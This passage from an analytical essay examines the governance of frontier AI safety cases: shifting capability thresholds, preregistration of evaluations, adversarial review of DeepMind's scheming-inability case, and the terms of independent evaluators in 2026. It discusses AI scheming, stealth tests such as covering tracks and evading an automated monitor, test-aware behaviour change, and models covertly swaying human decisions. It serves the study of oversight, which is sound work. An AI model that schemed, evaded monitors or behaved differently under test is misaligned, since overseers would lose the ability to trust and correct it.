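| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. | Rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. |
| March 2025 | Splits the threshold into fully automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress. | To clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards. |
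| April 2026 | Specifies that a doubling of progress means progress in AI capabilities overall, and not in researchers' productivity. | Readers had found the wording ambiguous. |
| July 2026 | Rules out a crossing while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and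 engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

A made-up example shows the effect of the July change. Suppose AI capabilities used to advance by 12 points a year on some index, and would now advance by only 6 without AI tools because other sources of progress are weakening. With the tools, they still advance by 12. AI has doubled the pace from 6 to 12, but the models have not crossed the threshold, which would require 24 points a year, twice the earlier pace. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend may well continue instead of accelerating. That argument is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to cross. The choice in April did too, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

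The July version took effect one week before the cut-off date for the company's August 2026 Risk Report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best task-based tests of AI research had by then saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, notes that Anthropic's own data showed capabilities accelerating, though short of the doubling in the definition. The exact wording therefore mattered to the report's conclusion.

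Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it worries about. The test is now whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to such a weapon.

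thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to respond to an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed one. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds that now look mistaken, because people rushing to release a model will find rationalisations. He accepts that a company should sometimes loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which discusses the February rewrite, he also objects that a company that wants a safety case badly enough can always produce one that convinces itself.

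*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, and that the value of the rewrite depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. This is a good defence of admitting that a promise was unrealistic, but a weaker defence of repeatedly adjusting a definition, because outsiders, and possibly people inside the company, can't tell whether the company understands the danger better or is reluctant to find that a model has crossed the threshold.

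Simmons and colleagues' rule for discarded observations suggests a partial remedy. For a year after rewriting a threshold, a developer could also report whether each model would have crossed the old version. It could apply a looser definition only to models it has not yet begun to test. The developer could still correct a bad threshold, but would find it harder to rewrite one to suit a particular model.

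### Registering tests of AI models

A developer can still preregister individual tests even if its thresholds change. Vaccaro proposed preregistering experiments that study AI models much as psychologists study volunteers, at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers can choose from thousands of defensible versions of such an experiment and run another in seconds for pennies.

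She demonstrated this with anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. She varied the model, the instructions, the question and other details to produce 2,430 versions of one experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than researchers usually find in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could accurately describe one version, or even report agreement between three models, and still give a false impression of the full set of results.

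Researchers using Vaccaro's form must give the exact model version, its settings, the full text of every prompt, and the limits on time, output and retries. They must also say how they will treat refusals and, if another model does the grading, give its version and instructions. They have to disclose their pilot tests, because someone who tries fifteen prompts and registers the one that worked has already done much of the search for a favourable result. The plan can branch if the researcher sets the rule beforehand. For example, the rule might be to give a model a longer context, of a stated length, if it gets under 20 per cent of a pilot right.

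Vaccaro argues that low cost is the reason to require preregistration, because researchers can afford to try many versions of a cheap experiment. Critics call it pointless when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar, but readers who rerun the published code don't see the versions that the researcher abandoned. Her argument is even stronger for safety tests, because outsiders usually can't run an unreleased model. Her form requires researchers to declare that they have not yet collected any data. A public register can't check this, which is the form's main weakness, but an evaluator with access to a developer's computing logs could.

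Even a team that follows its plan perfectly may test the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would therefore have regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For an existing model, a developer would have to justify three assumptions in particular:

- the evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm;
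- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones;
- the evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability.

Claims about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop before the danger arises. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions. They think developers may be able to justify them for misuse by people, but not yet for models acting on their own. Applied strictly, their rule could therefore stop much of the current work on advanced AI, which few governments seem likely to accept. A weaker rule that only required developers to publish their assumptions would still show critics where to look for defeaters.

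### A sample preregistration

The plan below uses invented figures and covers the test in the earlier safety case for cyber-attacks. It keeps the requirement that the model solve fewer than half of the tasks, but raises the number of tasks from 100 to 400. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would pass only about 62 per cent of the time with 100 tasks, but about 99 per cent with 400. The larger test therefore benefits a developer whose model is safe.

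| Item | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can solve fewer than half of a defined class of difficult hacking tasks. The 400 test tasks are a random sample of that class. |
| Model version | The exact version the company intends to release, plus a copy without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The team tests the copy. Any further training of the model requires a new test. |
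| Earlier trials | The team has tried six prompts and two sets of tools on 200 practice tasks. It has not seen the test tasks, which an outside evaluator holds. |
| Elicitation budget | Four engineers spend at least four weeks improving the model's score on the practice tasks. They may give it new tools or train the copy on hacking. They then freeze the best setup. |
| Stopping rule | Elicitation ends after four weeks unless the practice score rose by 3 points or more in the last week. In that case it continues a week at a time. If the score is still rising after eight weeks, the team withdraws the claim. The final test runs once, on all 400 tasks, and nobody sees the total until it ends. |
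| Scoring | The model gets ten attempts at each task, and one success is enough. The team reruns a crashed attempt once. A task with a second crash, a refusal or detected cheating counts as solved. |
| Threshold | A score of 183 or lower supports the claim. A model that could solve exactly half of such tasks would score that low less than 5 per cent of the time. |
| Result that would refute the claim | A score of 217 or higher refutes it. A score from 184 to 216 leaves it unproven, and the safety case may not rely on it. |
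| Check on the test | A model already known to solve well over half of such tasks must score at least 217. If it does not, the test supports nothing. |
| Record and changes | The outside evaluator holds the dated plan. The team logs each change and its reason, and the evaluator notes what results the team had seen by then. |

The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan on the day the plan arrives. The hash is a short code computed from the text, and almost any change to the text would produce a different code. The public could later confirm that nobody had changed the plan, without learning anything useful to an attacker in the meantime.

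Most of the entries settle choices that a hopeful team could otherwise make after seeing its score. They don't justify the limit of one half, which rests on security experts' judgement and a forecast of how much improved tools will help the model. The developer would have to defend those assumptions separately. The developer could also register ten evaluations and mention only the reassuring ones, so the evaluator should publish a list of every plan it holds, even while the contents stay secret.

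## Adversarial review of the argument

A team can follow a registered plan exactly and still rely on a mistaken assumption, such as the sample plan's limit of half the tasks. Adversarial review assigns people to look for flaws in such assumptions.

### What ordinary reviewers miss

Scientific journals send papers to outside experts before publication, and these reviewers usually read the finished manuscript and judge its originality as well as its methods. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues published a test of how many errors such reviewers catch. They took three reports of medical trials, removed the authors' names and added nine major errors to each. They asked 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0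 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. In studies of this kind, no reviewer has found every error and some have found none, according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*.

Adding reviewers can still leave many errors undetected. If each had a 30 per cent chance of spotting each error, three reviewers working independently would miss about a third of the errors. Real reviewers would probably miss more, because an error that one expert overlooks is often hard for others to see too.

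Training reviewers has not clearly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials varied a lot and the confidence interval was wide. Giving reviewers specific questions looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial report used an online tool that took them through nine points. They judged an average of 6.39 points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual process. But these points concerned whether authors had reported their methods fully and kept to their main outcome. Reviewers of a safety case also have to judge whether the argument has left something out, which is harder.

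### Rivals who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design an experiment together. Before they see any data, they write down what each side predicts and what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile replies in journals. Preregistration stops an author from quietly changing a plan, but the author can still choose an easy test, which a rival who has to approve the plan can object to.

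A prominent recent example tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find the relevant activity mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of each theory helped plan a joint experiment and registered their predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiment. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

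The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded each person's brain activity with one of three methods. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was on the screen.

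Each theory got some things right but failed on something important. The prefrontal cortex mostly showed no second burst and carried little information about some features of the pictures, such as which way a face was turned. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the areas did not stay synchronised as integrated information theory predicted.

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity and suggested that the recordings might have been too sparse to detect the missing synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory objected that people had seen every picture clearly, so the experiment could not distinguish conscious perception from unconscious processing. Outsiders also joined the dispute. In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling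 integrated information theory pseudoscience.

Some of these objections may be correct. But both camps helped design the experiment, and anyone can compare what they said afterwards with what they predicted. An adversarial collaboration may therefore help its readers most. A developer and a critic who thinks its model is dangerous could agree beforehand on the tasks, how much effort to put into elicitation, and what score would count against each of them. They might still disagree afterwards, but a board or regulator could more easily see which of them had changed their criteria after seeing the results.

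### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Companies more often appoint a devil's advocate than invite someone who actually disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared the two in experiments published in 2001. Groups considered a problem while one member argued against the majority, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate whose role was known to the group. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even compared with groups that knew their devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In other work by Nemeth's team, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of new arguments for the view they already held.

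People probably find it easier to discount an objection when they know that somebody was told to make it. They may also feel that they have dealt with it by listening politely. However, Nemeth's experiments were short laboratory discussions, and they measured the ideas people produced rather than the flaws they found in a long technical argument. An assigned critic also seems better than none. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. A developer should therefore look first for reviewers who already doubt its conclusion, and assign the role only if it can't find any.

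### Looking for defeaters step by step

A sincere critic still needs a method, since reading a long safety case can easily leave only a vague unease. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter form of safety case, provides one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. The safety case's authors first build the positive case, a chain of claims supported by evidence. They or others then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they record the remaining doubts and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The aim is a justification so thorough that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

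Defeaters can attack a claim in three ways, which the earlier cyber-attack example illustrates. The company claimed that its model could solve fewer than half of the test tasks and cited a score of 45 out of 100. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as another team getting the same model to solve 60. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a grader that marked correct answers as wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the score of 45 is accurate. For example, the test tasks might not resemble real attacks. A reviewer who looks for all three kinds of defeater at every step is less likely to stop after checking the figures.

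Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to write down the assumption that connects each claim to the ones below it. Barrett and colleagues give a made-up example in which a company claims it can detect a new type of cyber-attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The company supports this with separate time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. These add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Stating this assumption lets a reviewer ask who might cause a delay. The company's evidence for the shutdown step is a successful drill, which a reviewer could undercut by finding signs that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure.

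An unresolved defeater leaves its target unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the conclusion. To resolve it, the authors can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept the remaining risk. In principle, this rule would have stopped the Nimrod safety case team from signing off while hazards were still marked "Open".

This standard is hard to meet. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall. With 50 parts, each would need about 99.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the absolute value of such overall figures and use them mainly to compare arguments. Their demand also requires someone to decide which doubts are credible enough to need an answer, and an author who wants approval will probably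 find fewer of them credible than a critic would.

For this reason, Barrett and colleagues want opponents to do much of the searching. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm because a prosecutor is equally one-sided. They suggest that the people who wrote the argument first attack it themselves, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on it, and then outsiders, would look for further defeaters. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite a review of a missile defence system that found the system could launch by accident. One of the people involved attributed this finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

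Opposite biases cancel only if both sides have similar resources and someone impartial decides between them. The courtroom comparison is too optimistic because a safety case may meet neither condition. A developer may spend months on a safety case that critics have a week to read, and then decide for itself whether the critics are right.

Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case has not established its conclusion. An author can answer a list of 20 defeaters one at a time without addressing their combined effect. A counter-case combines the most serious ones into a single argument with its own evidence. Reviewers do not need to prove that the system will cause harm, which would be unfair to ask of people with little access to the system.

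### Outsiders review a DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of these methods on a real argument. Google DeepMind had published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

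Six people reviewed the case for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Most worked with a governance programme run by Arcadia Impact, and for some it was their first safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had much closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports.

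Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each first read the case alone to avoid influencing the others. Together they noticed many of the problems on this reading, which suggests that even a short review can be worthwhile if several people read independently. They then examined every step for defeaters, listed ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases.

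They praised the argument's clear presentation, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release the tests publicly. They also considered the case unusually open about its weaknesses compared with what most developers publish. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters they listed. But it had not estimated how much risk these doubts left or explained why that risk was acceptable. It said only that the doubts were important and that it expected its case to hold in the near future.

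#### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind's case never defined "severe harm". The company had written in another paper that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. This may be right as a political principle, but a reviewer cannot check a claim about severe harm without a definition of it. The reviewers drew their own definition from government and legal sources: a single incident that causes over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

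The definition matters for the reviewers' most striking objection. DeepMind argued that normal oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do, and that an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a bad change without hiding anything, and the usual checks did not stop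 it.

CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severity. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument was about deliberate sabotage. That would fairly defend a narrower claim than the one DeepMind made. But a saboteur might get a harmful change approved by making it look like an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike shows how much damage one approved change can do.

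#### What the tests covered

The reviewers could not tell exactly which system the safety case covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring. "Internal deployment" might mean use inside DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. So the reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with 11 components including memory, access controls and human reviewers. DeepMind had mainly tested one of these components, the language model.

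This gap weakens the second half of the argument. A model that seems unaware of its situation in a single test session may learn more from stored notes or the files it works with. A deployed system might also combine actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence, even if the model has little skill at concealment.

DeepMind had run 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine measured essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers considered the 11 tests equivalent to about three. They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim that the model lacked expert stealth. In one the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. Poor results on a third could reflect weak planning as much as a lack of stealth,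 and the remaining two were weak evidence against the claim.

Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison that gave the factor of 0.4 in the earlier Bayesian example. They found it useful that the method forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but said that the outputs "were not directly useful". They did not publish numerical estimates because these would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities on these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. Review teams with limited time could probably make that distinction without the formal method.

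#### How far to trust the review

In the three counter-cases, the reviewers argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on behavioural tests, on human oversight it had not described, and on evidence about the model but none about how the company manages safety. To support the second criticism, they cited DeepMind's own finding that models in one test swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection, which counts against an argument that depends on human overseers.

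Some of the reviewers' complaints carry less weight. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, was on the team, and several objections concern departures from the format he prefers. For instance, the reviewers disliked the claim that the model lacked either stealth or awareness, because their guidance discourages "either-or" arguments. But if severe harm required both abilities, lacking one would be enough to rule it out. Their more serious objection is that a model might cause severe harm with only one of these abilities.

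The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards of a decision to deploy a model, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They acknowledged that the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field. They had no way to measure what they missed, and they listed points they had not had time to pursue, such as the case's assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot.

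The review was a single response to a published document. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing description of the system before spending months on the rest. The paper does not record what DeepMind thought of the draft.

### A table of unresolved doubts

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse DeepMind's argument in August. They imagined RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the DeepMind review, so this was not an independent check of it.

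The team recorded 18 defeaters in a table, with the claim each one targets, its status and its severity. These five, lightly paraphrased, show the range.

| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| People differ from AIs in speed and volume of work, so oversight that suits people may not suit AIs. | Superseded | Low, because the company replaced the assumption with stricter controls |
| The AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, however little stealth it has. | Unresolved | High |
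| "Basic situational awareness" is so vague that a team could design or read the tests to suit the conclusion it wants. | Open | Moderate, and a better definition would fix it |
| A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. | Open | High for the claim that the model lacks the ability, but irrelevant to the controls |
| Working with the AI may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. | Open | High, and more evidence would not settle it |

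All but the first of the 18 defeaters were still open. The list changed the decision, although the team did not conclude that the safety case was bound to fail, since an open defeater may only show where someone needs to gather evidence. The team limited the AI to writing product code, added controls that did not depend on the model being incapable of harm, and asked RobotCorp only to invest in developing those controls further. The company would decide about deployment later.

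The exercise also showed that DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. Reviewers of a single model could easily miss this problem. Barrett and colleagues add that arguments from inability will probably stop working for the most capable models, which would make the quality of such controls much more important.

The table has no columns for who raised each defeater or who may close it. A developer adopting the format should add both, because a hopeful author can misjudge a defeater's severity and status.

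### Real opposition and ceremony

A company can follow all of these steps and still prevent them from changing anything. Barrett and colleagues suggest questions for detecting an argument that is coherent only because its authors have suppressed something. The questions ask whether the authors left out awkward facts, admitted a doubt in one section but ignored it in the conclusion, narrowed the definition of the system to make the argument work, or played down the disagreement of dissenting experts. When the team applied this check to its own RobotCorp case, it recorded "None identified". That may have been correct, since the case contained many acknowledged doubts, but authors are badly placed to notice what they have suppressed, so someone who disagrees with them should answer these questions.

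The value of a review also depends on what it can still change. A critic who finds a serious flaw before release can stop the release or narrow the safety claim. The DeepMind review came out in April 2026, about 11 months after the safety case. DeepMind had said the safety case would cover immediate successors of the model for four months. The review may have improved later safety cases, but it came too late to affect the use of that model. A company that invites critics only after it has acted gets some of the credit for openness with little risk to its plans.

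The reviewer should have the final say on whether an answer resolves a defeater, or at least be able to publish a disagreement in their own words. If the developer alone decides, the record will list many resolved defeaters whether or not the answers were good. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case had the same weakness, because it didn't show what the company had challenged.

Developers could also test their reviewers as Schroter and colleagues tested the *BMJ*'s. Someone outside the review would put several serious errors into a copy of a safety case, such as a missing hazard or a test that doesn't support its claim, and count how many the reviewers found. Suppose half of all safety cases contain one fatal flaw, and a reviewer finds it a third of the time and never raises a false alarm. That reviewer's approval would lower the chance of a fatal flaw only from 50 to 40 per cent.

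## Independent evaluators and the terms they work under

A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a safety case may have reasons not to report it, since the company may have hired them and may decide whether to invite them back. People often call reviewers independent just because they work for another organisation, as was the case with QinetiQ's staff on the Nimrod. But independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays them, who sets the questions, what the evaluator may see and who can stop publication. An evaluator may, for example, set their own questions but need the company's permission to publish.

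### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such terms matter comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the old arrangement. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, which they called back-checks. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

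Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors working under the new terms were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a polluting plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

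Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the experiment didn't simply replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. Because Duflo and colleagues chose at random which plants would be audited under the new terms, they could be confident that the terms caused the change. But they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

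Many of the old auditors probably knew their readings were wrong, so this is evidence about incentives in general more than about motivated reasoning. An engineer can also check a reading by measuring the chimney again, but evaluators have no equally simple way to check a judgement that an AI model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

### Who pays for drug trials

Medical researchers have studied the effect of funding by itself. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017) drew on 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by a drug or device manufacturer with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report results that favoured the product, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable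 results, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of a trial's methods, and somewhat better on blinding. The difference in results probably comes from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. An AI evaluator who follows good procedures could be biased in the same way if the developer picks the question.

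This review is weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned sponsors at random, and companies may sponsor trials of better drugs. That cannot explain the results of some head-to-head trials, however. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90 per cent of company-sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's product. Their paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, lists three claims that cannot all be true.

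### The AI agreements of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The White House accord that both companies signed later that month included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, which left the terms to private negotiation.

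Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But as late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

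Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. The table lists the main terms. They come from Anthropic's post about Accenture and from the companies' statements as reported by NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*), Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026) and thezvi.

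| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices. Six staff have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but cannot veto publication. |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, attempts to make models misbehave, and safeguards. | Anthropic pays for the work. The two had not settled access or reporting when they announced it. |
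| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people work there for four months. | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to, and Apollo needs confirmation before publishing what staff tell it. |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. | The first phase covers only that run. A second assessment awaits agreement on its scope. |
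| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over about six weeks. | Selected models and approved researchers only. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training. | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. |

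#### Choice and payment

In every row of the table, the developer agreed to give that particular evaluator access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves the individual members of the evaluator's team. No AI developer has accepted anything like Gujarat's random assignment.

Payment terms vary more between evaluators. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a large amount of free computing credit from the companies it evaluates. If they withdrew the credit, it could buy ordinary access elsewhere, but not access to an unreleased model.

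Accenture's independence is much more open to question. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what they considered the minimum conditions for independence, and over 200 had signed by October. Under the letter's financial conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

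Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture now sells companies help adopting the product its subsidiary evaluates. A bad finding would hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's, even if nobody mentioned this to the evaluators.

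Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It is too large to depend on a single client, and Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Anthropic has said that money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying now because the work is urgent. That explains why Anthropic would pay an evaluator directly, but not why it would choose one with such a large stake in Anthropic's products.

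#### Scope and access

An evaluator with no commercial ties may still be unable to test everything it needs to. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so no developer chose or paid it when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards to fix a problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

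METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest in the table. Anthropic employees may share information with METR's team much as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

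Apollo's questions come in the form of four claims to assess:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are worth checking, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. But each claim is worded as something the company hopes is true, and an evaluator who spends four months on them may never ask what the list leaves out. Leveson had the same worry about regulators reading safety cases. One omission, thezvi points out, is that none of the four OpenAI projects tests whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can at least report which questions it could not assess. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would also examine how test results affect decisions about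 releasing models.

#### Publication

Evaluators' freedom to publish seems to have grown during 2026. When METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. By October, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's reports. METR can also say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic does not give all evaluators these rights. It has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information than METR. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Inexperienced evaluators do make mistakes, but the company could correct those by commenting on a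 draft, and it needs the power of approval only if it might want to block a report.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes an unusual restriction on publishing what employees say in conversation. If an engineer mentioned, for example, that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it another way, such as from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

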